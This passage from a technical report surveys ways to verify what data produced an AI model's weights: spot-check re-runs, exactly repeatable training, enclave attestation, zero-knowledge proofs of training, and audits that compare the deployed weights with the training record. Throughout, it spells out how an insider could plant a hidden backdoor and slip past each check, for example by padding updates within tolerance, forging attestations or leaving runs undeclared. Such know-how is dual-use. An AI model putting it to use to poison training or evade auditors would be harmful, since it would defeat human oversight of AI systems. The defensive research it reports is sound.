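|---|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | Switched to another run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and memory of earlier data cut off abruptly |
| Inventing checkpoints | Interpolated between the fifth checkpoint and the final weights | The validation loss could look normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing |
| Skipping listed data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The test distinguished even small omissions from none |
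| Adding unlisted data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% more text from GitHub, to one segment | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved suspiciously far |

File D adds unlisted data. The auditor can't test whether a model has memorised a record that she doesn't know exists, so she must rely on side effects such as unusual movement of the weights. In this experiment, 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned records in the earlier example, at 2,000 tokens each, would contain about 500,000, or a fiftieth as much. The company could also remove an equal amount of listed data to keep the movement normal. The subtraction test can expose a large swap of this kind, but probably not one of 250 records.

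Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors and would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. It would also miss small changes made directly to the weights. An insider might hide a larger addition of data by using a lower learning rate than the company reports, which would shrink the suspicious movement. The protocol builds on Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which outlines a wider system for checking that large training runs follow agreed rules. Choi and colleagues say that Shavit's paper defines the harder problem of verifying the settings as well as the data, but doesn't solve it.

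The tests themselves take about 1.3% as much computation as training. For each segment, the auditor calculates the loss on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Choi and colleagues assume that calculating a loss takes a third as much computation as training on the same record, which gives 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This doesn't include re-running any segments, which is the only part of the protocol with much chance of catching a small file D.

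### How much an auditor has to re-run

Suppose that a run has 1,000 segments, the company has altered k of them, and the auditor re-runs a randomly chosen share q. If re-running an altered segment always exposes it, her chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − q)^k

With three altered segments, re-running 5% of the training gives a 14% chance of detection. A 95% chance requires re-running about 63%, which comes from solving (1 − q)³ = 0.05, where q is the fraction re-run.

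| Altered segments | Chance of detection if she re-runs 5% | Share she must re-run for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

Spot checks therefore work well against large deceptions. If a million records are divided among 1,000 segments and a company falsely claims to have trained on safety data in 100 of them, an auditor who re-runs only 30 segments will probably catch it. But an insider could fit 250 poisoned records into one segment, and the auditor would have to re-run nearly all the training to be confident of finding them.

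The alteration may not show up in other segments. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a paper on outsourced fine-tuning, explains that later steps remain valid after someone corrupts an earlier one, because the company calculates them correctly from the corrupted weights. If an insider adds file D in segment 400, segments 401 to 1,000 will all pass.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random selection. In their system, the provider records the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and seals these records before learning which steps the auditor will check. The auditor concentrates on steps with unusual values and samples the rest at random. The results depended on the kind of cheating. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, the unusual steps included 9 of the 15 with an altered learning rate but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. On a smaller model,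 compared with random selection, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates but increased it by 38% with skipped updates. An insider who knew the rule would probably add his data to an ordinary-looking step, so an auditor looking for file D shouldn't rely on unusual values to find it.

Concentrating the re-runs on the end of training seems more useful, because that is the most promising time to insert a loyalty. Re-running the last 200 segments and a random 5% of the other 800 would take 24% as much compute as the original training. The insider could move his data to an earlier segment, where the auditor would probably miss it, but later training might then weaken the loyalty.

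In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead check updates during the run. After every update, their software adds a compact fingerprint of the weights to a signed chain of records. Someone who swapped the weights between updates would have to match the fingerprint. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. In tests, the system detected added data much more reliably than Choi and colleagues' statistical method.

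However, Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run. At a 1% checking rate, the formula above gives a 95% chance of detection only if an attacker has altered about 300 updates. With three altered updates, the chance is about 3%. The system also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs beside the training code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. That assumption is reasonable for a researcher competing on a public leaderboard, which is one of the system's intended uses, but much riskier for a company that owns the computers and can assign a team of engineers to break the program.

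Re-running also requires storage. According to Xia and colleagues, a checkpoint has to include the optimiser state, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule as well as the weights. In the running example, this brings each checkpoint to about 10 TB, so the twenty checkpoints suggested earlier would need 200 TB instead of 40. To save space, *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific research, publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data and then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. An AI company could do the same if someone outside the company drew the segments during the run, but an auditor who became suspicious a year later could not obtain any other segments.

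### Why two honest runs differ

The arithmetic so far holds only if re-running an altered segment exposes the alteration, which depends on how closely an honest re-run matches the original.

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

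A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most large models, splits each long sum among thousands of threads. The small programs that do this, called kernels, divide the work to suit each GPU's number of processing units and memory size. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which numbers are added. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) lists other causes of differences between chips. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

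Each difference is tiny, but training repeats these operations so many times that the weights drift apart. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), three types of GPU produced different models even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results.

An auditor who can't expect identical weights has to accept any result within a tolerance, and a patient insider could exploit this. Suppose that honest re-runs differ by 0.1% of the distance that the weights move in a segment, and that the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.2%. An insider adds enough unlisted data to every segment to push the weights 0.1% of that distance in the direction he wants. Random errors partly cancel out, but his pushes would add up, and over 1,000 segments they could amount to a whole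 segment of hidden training. An auditor who re-ran everything might still accept every segment, because she would start each one from a saved checkpoint that already included the earlier pushes. If she checked the direction of the differences, she might notice that they all pointed the same way. Exactly repeatable training would be a much better defence, because even the smallest unrecorded push would change the hash.

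### Making training repeat exactly

Srivastava and colleagues tried to make re-run training produce the same results on different GPUs. In their method, the company trains at a higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the result of each layer, which removes most of the small differences. But two nearly equal results can still round differently if they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU calculates 0.1499 and another calculates 0.1501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.1 and 0.2. The company therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies that choice when her own result is close to the same boundary.

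The method gave identical weights on every pairing of the three GPU types, both for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the model's weights at each step. Only about 20 to 25 recorded choices per step made a difference, so most of the log was unnecessary.

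If a training run can be repeated exactly, an auditor can also show where it went wrong. She trains the model herself and puts hashes of her checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If her root differs from the company's, they compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed segment. This can help prove misconduct, but the auditor has to repeat the whole run first.

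The rounding log gives a dishonest company a small opening to influence the result by choosing which way to round in close cases. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too weak to plant a particular backdoor, because the company still has to use the declared data and can change only a few rounding decisions. They leave a full analysis to later work, along with training spread over many GPUs, which is how companies train large models.

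Donaghy and colleagues used 48 GPUs to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters from the company Gensyn, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat a step of the training on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits. To make this possible, the training software always adds numbers in the same order, even when another order would be faster, and feeds in the data in an order that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. It uses reproducible operations of the kind proposed in *Verde* (2025), an earlier paper with several of the same authors. The team published a hash for each step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

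If auditors repeated every step and all the hashes matched, they would have strong evidence for claim 3, that the declared data and nothing else produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps. At 4.7 million tokens per step, the run has roughly 85,000 steps, and an insider needs only a few unchecked ones. The volunteers therefore need a public list of unverified steps.

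By the developers' figures, training OPEN-1B this way took about five times as much computation as it would have with ordinary optimised software, even though they used 8-bit arithmetic to speed it up. The software is also proprietary. A company might accept the extra computation for post-training alone. If post-training normally accounted for a tenth of the total and then needed five times as much, the total would rise by 40%. But Donaghy and colleagues tested only pre-training, on a model hundreds of times smaller than the one in the running example.

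Exact repetition may be cheaper if the auditor uses the same type of GPU as the company. Xia and colleagues used deterministic settings to reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though they trained only LoRA adapters rather than the full set of weights. An auditor could also leave the company's training software unchanged and imitate its GPUs. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses carefully designed tests to work out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round and order their additions, so that a CPU can reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly. CPUs are much slower than GPUs at this work, so this method is probably better suited to settling a dispute over one step than to repeating a whole run. A full re-run would also have to reproduce other operations, including combining results from many GPUs.

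### What changes for reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the company can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. The memorisation test probably wouldn't work for reinforcement learning either, because a model predicts its own answers well even before training on them, and training makes the low-scoring answers less likely. The replay experiments by Xia and colleagues and by Donaghy and colleagues also used datasets fixed in advance.

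If the company has kept every output, as recommended earlier, an auditor can divide the work into three checks:

- **The weight update.** She trains the earlier weights on the stored outputs and scores and compares the result with the company's. At this point the outputs are ordinary training data, so the methods for exact repetition should work.
- **The scores.** She runs the recorded grader on the stored outputs, using the stored copies of any web pages or other tool results.
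- **The outputs.** She checks whether the model could have written them.

With a checkpoint every fifty updates, an auditor who wants to check update 437 can load the weights from update 400 and repeat 37 updates. She doesn't have to regenerate any of the text, which would otherwise be a large part of the work. If the training repeats exactly, she also recovers the exact weights that produced the outputs for the next update. She can then test a suspicious output against those weights instead of making a rough estimate from a nearby checkpoint.

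Checking that the model wrote the outputs is harder, since generating text has its own sources of variation. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for deterministic inference, reports that GPUs of different generations round slightly differently, so repeating an output exactly requires the same type of chip. The deterministic settings in common software cover only some operations. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) reports that results can also depend on which other jobs share the GPU. Such variation can change the answers, and it can also make the software that generates them produce different results from the software that trains on them, even when both use the same weights.

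An auditor who can't reproduce an answer exactly can still estimate how likely the model was to produce it. This should expose a crude forgery, but not an insider who generated a hundred genuine answers to each prompt and kept the one most favorable to the chief executive. To prevent such selection, the company should fix the random seed for each batch before generating it. The seed could combine the latest witnessed tree head with a random number that someone outside the company publishes afterwards. If generation repeats exactly, the auditor can then check that the stored answers match what the seed produces. If it doesn't, and the auditor's rerun produces an answer that the insider discarded, the company can attribute the mismatch to numerical differences, and the auditor may not be able to prove otherwise.

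All these checks also require computing power. An auditor who wants to re-run most of the post-training of a trillion-parameter model needs a large cluster, probably with the same type of GPU as the original run, and few organisations outside the industry have one. She could borrow the company's cluster, but the company's leaders could then have the machines return the expected hashes without redoing the training, so she would need independent evidence of what the machines had run.

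## Evidence from secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor may be unable to re-run the training because the company won't share its data and weights, or because she has no cluster she trusts. She could instead rely on secure hardware that signs a statement about which code ran on which inputs, or on a zero-knowledge proof that training on the committed data produced the final weights. With either, she checks a short file and doesn't need to see the data.

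### How a chip vouches for a training run

Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can record what software the machine has loaded. As the server starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the TPM folds the hash into a running value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

In a process called measured boot, software can add to this value but can't set it to a number of its choice, so the final value depends on every program and their order. If someone has altered the training script, the final value will be different.

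Measured boot shows what the machine loaded, but an administrator might still change a program's memory while it runs. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops the operating system, and anyone who controls it, from reading or changing its contents.

Remote attestation lets an auditor check all this from elsewhere. The chip holds a private key that nobody should be able to extract. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded values. She checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the values with the ones she expects, which she can calculate by building the published software herself. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old attestation.

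For a provenance record, the measured program would hash the starting checkpoint, refuse any file that isn't under the manifest's root, train the model and hash the result. The chip would then sign a statement like this one, with invented values:

```
code              41d7…90b2
starting weights  a90e…3c18
data root         7c3b…f5d4
final weights     e25f…08a6
```

This would close a gap in the logging scheme described earlier, where an administrator could turn off the inclusion check for one run. Here the check is part of the measured code, so removing it would change the first line. But the auditor has to read the code as well as compare its hash. If the approved program also downloaded a file labeled as configuration without hashing it, an insider could use that download to bring in file D, and every value would still match.

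### Two prototypes

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype called AICert. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, built it with the security startup Mithril Security. AICert fine-tunes a model on rented GPUs and uses TPM measurements to produce a signed bill of materials that ties the code, the training data and the amount of computation to the final weights. An auditor who has the data can hash it and check that the hash matches the bill of materials.

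The prototype worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data that was already public, so it didn't test whether a company could keep its data secret. It also used a virtual TPM, which is software that the cloud provider runs in place of a chip, so the auditor has to trust Microsoft. Nobody outside the project had audited it, and its developers had not tested how well it resisted attack. Aguirre and Millet say that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also acknowledge that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data. The claim about backdoors isn't reliable, because AICert would issue a valid certificate for a run on a poisoned file that the company had listed.

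Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test models rather than train them. Their protocol is for a company and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the company loads it into a separate enclave that converts it to lower precision. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the converted ones.
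2. The company sends encrypted weights to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test, and a transparency log receives the signed result.
3. A user can later send prompts to the model in another enclave, which refuses to run unless the weights match the ones that passed the test.

The conversion step is closest to a training record because it links old weights to new ones through a declared operation. Schnabl and colleagues say this step could handle fine-tuning, but they didn't build that version. The test would help against the insurer's trick that Luck and colleagues describe, because a company can't train on questions it has never seen.

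The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but reported in 2025 that these GPUs could not yet work together on one model. In the running example, a checkpoint with its optimiser state takes up 10 TB, which would fill the memory of 125 GPUs with 80 GB each. Neither prototype comes close to showing that a company could attest a training run of that size.

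### When the suspect owns the data centre

An attestation is only as reliable as the organisations and people behind it. The chip maker controls the keys that make a chip's signature believable, so a thief or government that obtained them could sign a statement about a run that never happened. The firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, may contain mistakes. When someone finds one, auditors can stop accepting attestations from the affected version, but old attestations become doubtful too. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also defeated protections of this kind.

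Physical access matters less when a customer rents an enclave from a large cloud provider, which has little reason to attack its own servers. It matters much more when the suspects lead a company that owns its data centre. They can give a trusted team a locked room, months of time and as many servers as it needs to destroy. If the team extracts a signing key from one chip, it can forge a valid attestation for a clean run and attach it to weights trained on file D.

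Secure hardware therefore protects well against an engineer who has only a login, but less well against a chief executive. It still makes an executive's attack harder, because a few specialists have to take part and any of them might report it.

The company could strengthen the evidence by training in someone else's building. The auditor could also inspect and seal the servers when they arrive, and accept attestations only from the chips on her list. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the work on hardware from different vendors. A forger would then have to defeat every vendor's hardware, but anyone who defeated one vendor's hardware could steal the data.

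A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, relies less on chips inside the machines of the company being checked. Devices on the network record evidence of the data centre's work, and several different trusted computers, isolated from outside networks, recompute a random sample of that work. The plan also includes physical monitoring. The company's data would stay inside the isolated environment, but both sides would have to agree on who builds and guards that environment. The plan could use zero-knowledge proofs instead of isolated recomputation if they mature enough.

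### What a proof of training shows

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a company show that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset while revealing nothing else about the model or the data (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). The auditor sees commitments to the starting weights, the data and the final weights, and usually a description of the training method, but not the records, the weights or any of the intermediate calculations. She doesn't have to trust a chip maker, because the company could not produce a valid proof of a false statement without breaking the cryptography or getting extremely lucky.

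It may seem strange that anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in training is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a small example shows how a random test can catch a mistake. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50
```

The auditor picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 2). She multiplies B by r to get (17, 23), then multiplies A by the result to get (63, 143). Multiplying C by r also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, she would have got (63, 145) and rejected it. With n rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about n³ steps and the test about 3n². For n = 16,384, the test takes less than 1/5,000 as many steps. The company has to commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose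 errors that cancel out.

This test doesn't hide anything by itself, so real systems combine similar ideas with commitments to let the company answer random challenges without revealing the matrices. Many use the sumcheck method, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of challenges. A sum of about a million terms needs only twenty rounds. For functions that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand.

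Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies several reasons. GPUs train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter, on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, some 200 times the size of the model's weights at 2 bytes each. To fit on a single GPU, the software has to process one layer at a time. It also has to commit to all the intermediate results and move them in and out of memory.

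The same review reports that VeriLoRA, a system for proving LoRA fine-tuning, takes two to four minutes to prove each step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

### From image classifiers to frontier models

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) introduced ZkAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* and used it to prove training steps for small image classifiers and a recommender system. A company training a model commits to its data, uses public randomness to fix the order of the data, and proves each update. An auditor can then send any program, such as one that counts certain records, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program on the committed data and weights. This would let an auditor ask questions about secret data, as long as the company agreed to answer them.

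ZkAudit took up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one image, and each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check. The researchers trained the models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the complete runs. The method reveals the model's architecture, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't protect against poisoned data.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models with LoRA adapters. Before training, the company commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a manifest of settings. It then proves every step and combines the proofs into a single proof of about 4 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The proof can enforce quotas, such as a limit on medical examples, without revealing which examples the run used. But the categories come from labels in the company's own data, so an insider could evade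 a quota by mislabelling file D.

In the default configuration, with records of about 2,000 tokens, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving the one million records in the running example in batches of 64 would take about three days, which seems practical. But Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model or give its size, so readers can't tell how much longer a larger model would take. The step counts also seem inconsistent, since one pass over the larger dataset should take about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size, but the results for one pass refer to 10,000.

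The system replaces ordinary arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, and accepts any update within a small tolerance. An insider might therefore push every update slightly in the same direction, as he could when training is checked by inexact re-running. Akgül and colleagues argue that limiting the error at each step defeats such attacks, but their tests don't appear to include many small pushes that add up.

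Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to reach much larger models. The company would commit to far more than it proves:

1. Before training, it publishes a commitment to the training procedure, the data and the initial weights.
2. At every step, it commits to six intermediate results in each layer of the model. Devices belonging to the auditor hash the messages between servers, so the company can't later invent a run that its servers never performed.
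3. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor chooses steps, and numbers within them, at random.
4. The company repeats the chosen calculations from stored weights. It then proves that the results match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

The proof would cover the calculations that GPUs perform, including rounding. The random test shown above fails here because rounding can make the two answers differ even when C is right. The auditor instead checks a sample of individual numbers. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss every error about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if only one number in 100,000 were wrong, a sample of that size would miss every error about 95% of the time.

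Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a company trained on twice as much data as it declared, checking seven random inputs against the committed dataset would expose it 99% of the time. By their formula, if only 250 records in a million were unlisted, the same chance of detection would take about 18,400 checks.

Most of the proposal's figures are projections, but the team did measure how much training slows when it is made exactly repeatable. A 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%. For a 405-billion-parameter model, they estimate that proving one full training step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would take about 80 years, so they plan for ten full steps and some 10,600 smaller checks. They estimate that these proofs would cost $326,000 for a $100 million run.

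No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight, for a full language model in the arithmetic GPUs normally use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of their plan and say failure would force a redesign. They hope for a working demonstration in about three years. They also expect between 100 and 1,000 random hardware errors in a run of this size, so an insider might disguise tampering as hardware error.

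| | Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small image classifiers and a recommender | Language model of unstated size | 405 billion parameters, on paper |
| Training method | Ordinary gradient descent | LoRA fine-tuning | Pre-training |
| Proving time | Measured: up to 328 seconds per image per step | Measured: 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step at 2,048 tokens in the main tests | Projected: 7 hours per full step on 1,024 GPUs |
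| Steps proved | All, by design | All | A random sample |
| Effect on training | Measured: accuracy fell by up to 0.7 points | Measured: prediction error (perplexity) rose 2–3% | Projected: training costs 2–10% more |
| Main assumptions | Architecture is public; approximate arithmetic is acceptable | Base model stays frozen; small errors are acceptable | Training repeats exactly; auditor can monitor the network |

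Some papers use "proof of training" for a weaker claim. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that committed weights achieve a stated result on sequences the auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which is possible because the proof doesn't cover those steps. A company could pass this test whatever data it trained the model on, so the proof can't support claim 3, that the listed data and nothing else produced the model.

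### Reinforcement learning and outside answers

Secure hardware suits reinforcement learning best in principle, because one measured program could generate the answers, run the grader and update the weights. An insider could not discard inconvenient answers without changing the code. They could still stop the run and restart it with another seed until they liked the result, so the program should log every start before it generates anything.

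Zero-knowledge proofs are less developed. Akgül and colleagues describe how to extend their system to preference training, but report no tests of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open problem, and recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a simple program can grade the answers. The company would have to commit to the random seeds, prove that the model's answers follow from them, and prove that every score is correct. A reward model would need its own proof of training. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable reward-model service, which would address only the scoring.

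The outputs in the running example come to 200 billion tokens, and generating them is a large part of the problem. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's claim, which has not been peer-reviewed, that it can generate and prove 53 tokens a second on one GPU with a 31-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1,000 GPUs would need about 44 days to produce the example's outputs, and the example's model is roughly 30 times larger. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for overseeing models in use, concludes that such proofs need more research before anyone can use them on frontier models. None of the four vendors it examined offers them as a product.

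Human labels and web pages create a different difficulty, because no calculation can show what a person would have answered. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all calculations that depend on outside sources of this kind, even if the auditor has more time than the original calculation took. But an efficient proof becomes possible if the outside source signs each answer. For post-training, this suggests that annotators should sign their own labels and that an independent service should sign copies of the web pages a model reads. The signatures wouldn't show that the labels were honest, and the company's leaders could still hire annotators who would sign whatever the leaders wanted.

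### Choosing between the three methods

| | Re-running | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About the same as the original training for a full check, and more if it must repeat exactly | Potentially modest, but untested at frontier scale | About 1,000 times the cost of a LoRA step; 2–10% of training if the sampled design works |
| Confidentiality | Auditor sees the data and weights | Data stays hidden unless someone breaks the enclave | Data and weights stay hidden |
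| Trust required | Auditor and the computers she uses | Chip maker, firmware and anyone with physical access | The cryptography and proof software, plus network devices in the sampled design |
| Reinforcement learning | Can check updates and scores from stored outputs | Suitable in principle | Not yet practical |

For a company that wants to start now, the most sensible option is probably attested training in a data centre that its leaders don't control, with an auditor re-running some of the steps. Attestation would make it difficult to alter the steps the auditor doesn't re-run, and the re-runs might expose a forged attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs may become the better choice for adapters fairly soon, but a company post-training all the weights of a frontier model can't use them yet.

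All three methods can show that a particular run followed its committed inputs, but not that no other run took place. Suppose an auditor has a flawless proof that checkpoint X and the listed files produced checkpoint Y. The company might still have trained X on an unlisted file before the recorded run, or trained Y on one afterwards and released the result. An unbroken chain of proofs back to the start of pre-training would rule out the first possibility. Requiring a proof for any weights that reach customers would rule out the second, if someone outside the company enforced the requirement. The proof also would not show how many other candidates the company had trained and rejected.

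To detect other runs, the auditor has to monitor the computers themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all of this traffic. This could expose an undeclared run in a data centre the auditor monitors, but not in one she doesn't know about.

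## Auditing a model against its record

A proof about one run can't reveal an undeclared one, so an auditor has to compare the whole record with the deployed model and with evidence from outside the record. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar task with nuclear material, and checks separately whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Recomputing hashes does much to show that a provenance record is correct. Completeness is harder to check, because the auditor is looking for files and runs that someone left out.

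### Starting with the witnesses

The auditor should collect the log's tree heads from the witnesses before she contacts the company, so that the company has to decide what to show her without knowing which tree heads she holds. She should also get the witnesses' public keys, and the list of people entitled to approve data, from someone who isn't under suspicion.

She then asks the company for every log entry, rebuilds the Merkle tree on her own computer and compares its roots with the tree heads that witnesses signed. If someone has altered entry 850 of the 1,025 in the running example, the tree heads signed before that entry was added will match and all the later ones won't. With hourly countersignatures, the first mismatch narrows the search to about two entries. She also notes any long interval without a countersignature, since the company could have dropped entries during it.

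For each entry, the auditor checks that the signature is valid, that the signer had authority to approve that kind of input, and that the signer's key was in force at that point in the log. Staff records can also help, because if an approver was on leave the day an entry was signed, an administrator may have logged in as the approver.

The auditor then recomputes the hashes from the stored data with her own software, preferably using an outside custodian's copy. Hashing all 808 GB of text would take about eleven minutes at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for hashing models. She should also check the counts, because checking the hashes of the files present won't reveal missing ones. The 25 files should contain a million records in total, and the reinforcement-learning updates should be numbered from 1 to 1,000, with 10,000 outputs each.

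### Tracing the weights backwards

A company could present a flawless history of a model that nobody uses. The auditor should therefore start with the weights on the machines that answer users. She hashes them, finds the entry that lists that hash as its result, reads off the hash of the weights that went in, and repeats the process until she reaches the starting checkpoint. With invented hashes, she might find this:

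| Weights | How the company made them, by its own account | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| f3a8 | Conversion to lower precision | 77d0 |
| 77d0 | Merge of two checkpoints | b41e and 902c |
| b41e | Reinforcement learning, updates 1 to 1,000 | 5a6f |
| 5a6f | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | 0d93 |
| 0d93 | Starting checkpoint | – |
| 902c | No entry | Unknown |

The deployed model's lineage is incomplete because checkpoint 902c, which went into the merge, has no history. An auditor who followed only b41e at the merge would reach the starting checkpoint and find nothing wrong. Checkpoint 902c contributed only 5% to the merge, but that is weak reassurance because an insider who knew the percentage could have made the changes in 902c twenty times as large.

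Matching hashes show only that each step's output is the next step's input, so each step needs its own test. The auditor can repeat the conversion and the merge, which are simple arithmetic. She needs a re-run or an attestation for the training steps. She should also state in her findings where the trace ended, since she can't rule out a loyalty the model acquired before that point.

### Comparing the record with other traces

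The auditor should list every gap before asking about any of them, then look for evidence in records kept for other purposes. An insider who kept file D out of the manifest may have forgotten about the record of payment for it.

| Trace | What it might reveal | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | A training job with no manifest | Cluster administrators |
| Storage access log | A job that read an unlisted file, or a person who copied a checkpoint | Storage administrators |
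| Invoices and annotators' pay | Data that the company bought but never listed | Finance staff, though the vendor has its own copy |
| Accelerator use | Computation that no declared job explains | Whoever controls the machines |
| Release and serving logs | Weights that reached users without approval | Serving engineers |

The simplest test for file D is to check the storage access log. The post-training jobs in the running example should have read 25 files of demonstrations and preferences. If they read 26, the auditor should ask to see the extra one. An invoice can reveal a file even if someone has removed entries from the storage log. Suppose a vendor billed the company for 45,000 demonstrations, but the manifest lists 40,000 before filtering. The other 5,000 may have failed an inspection on delivery, in which case the vendor should have a complaint or a refund on file.

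The most useful traces are those held by someone other than the operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that measurements such as utilisation counters come from chips the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to make those measurements trustworthy doesn't exist yet.

### Accounting for the compute

An auditor can calculate the most computation that anyone could have used in secret by subtracting the computation in the declared jobs from what the machines could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, called compute accounting, as a way for a data centre's operator to show that too little computation is left over for a large forbidden training run. However, training a secret loyalty into a model may need only a very small run.

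Suppose that a company has 10,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run its models. In 30 days they provide

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million accelerator-hours

After the auditor subtracts the declared jobs, repairs and idle time, 100,000 hours, or 1.4% of the total, remain unexplained. The company might reasonably consider that good record-keeping.

Training takes about six operations for each token and each active parameter, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how the weights should change. The active parameters are the ones that the model uses for a given token, which in some designs are a small part of the whole. Suppose that the trillion-parameter model in the running example has 100 billion active parameters, and that an insider fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, or 5,000 records of average length. This takes

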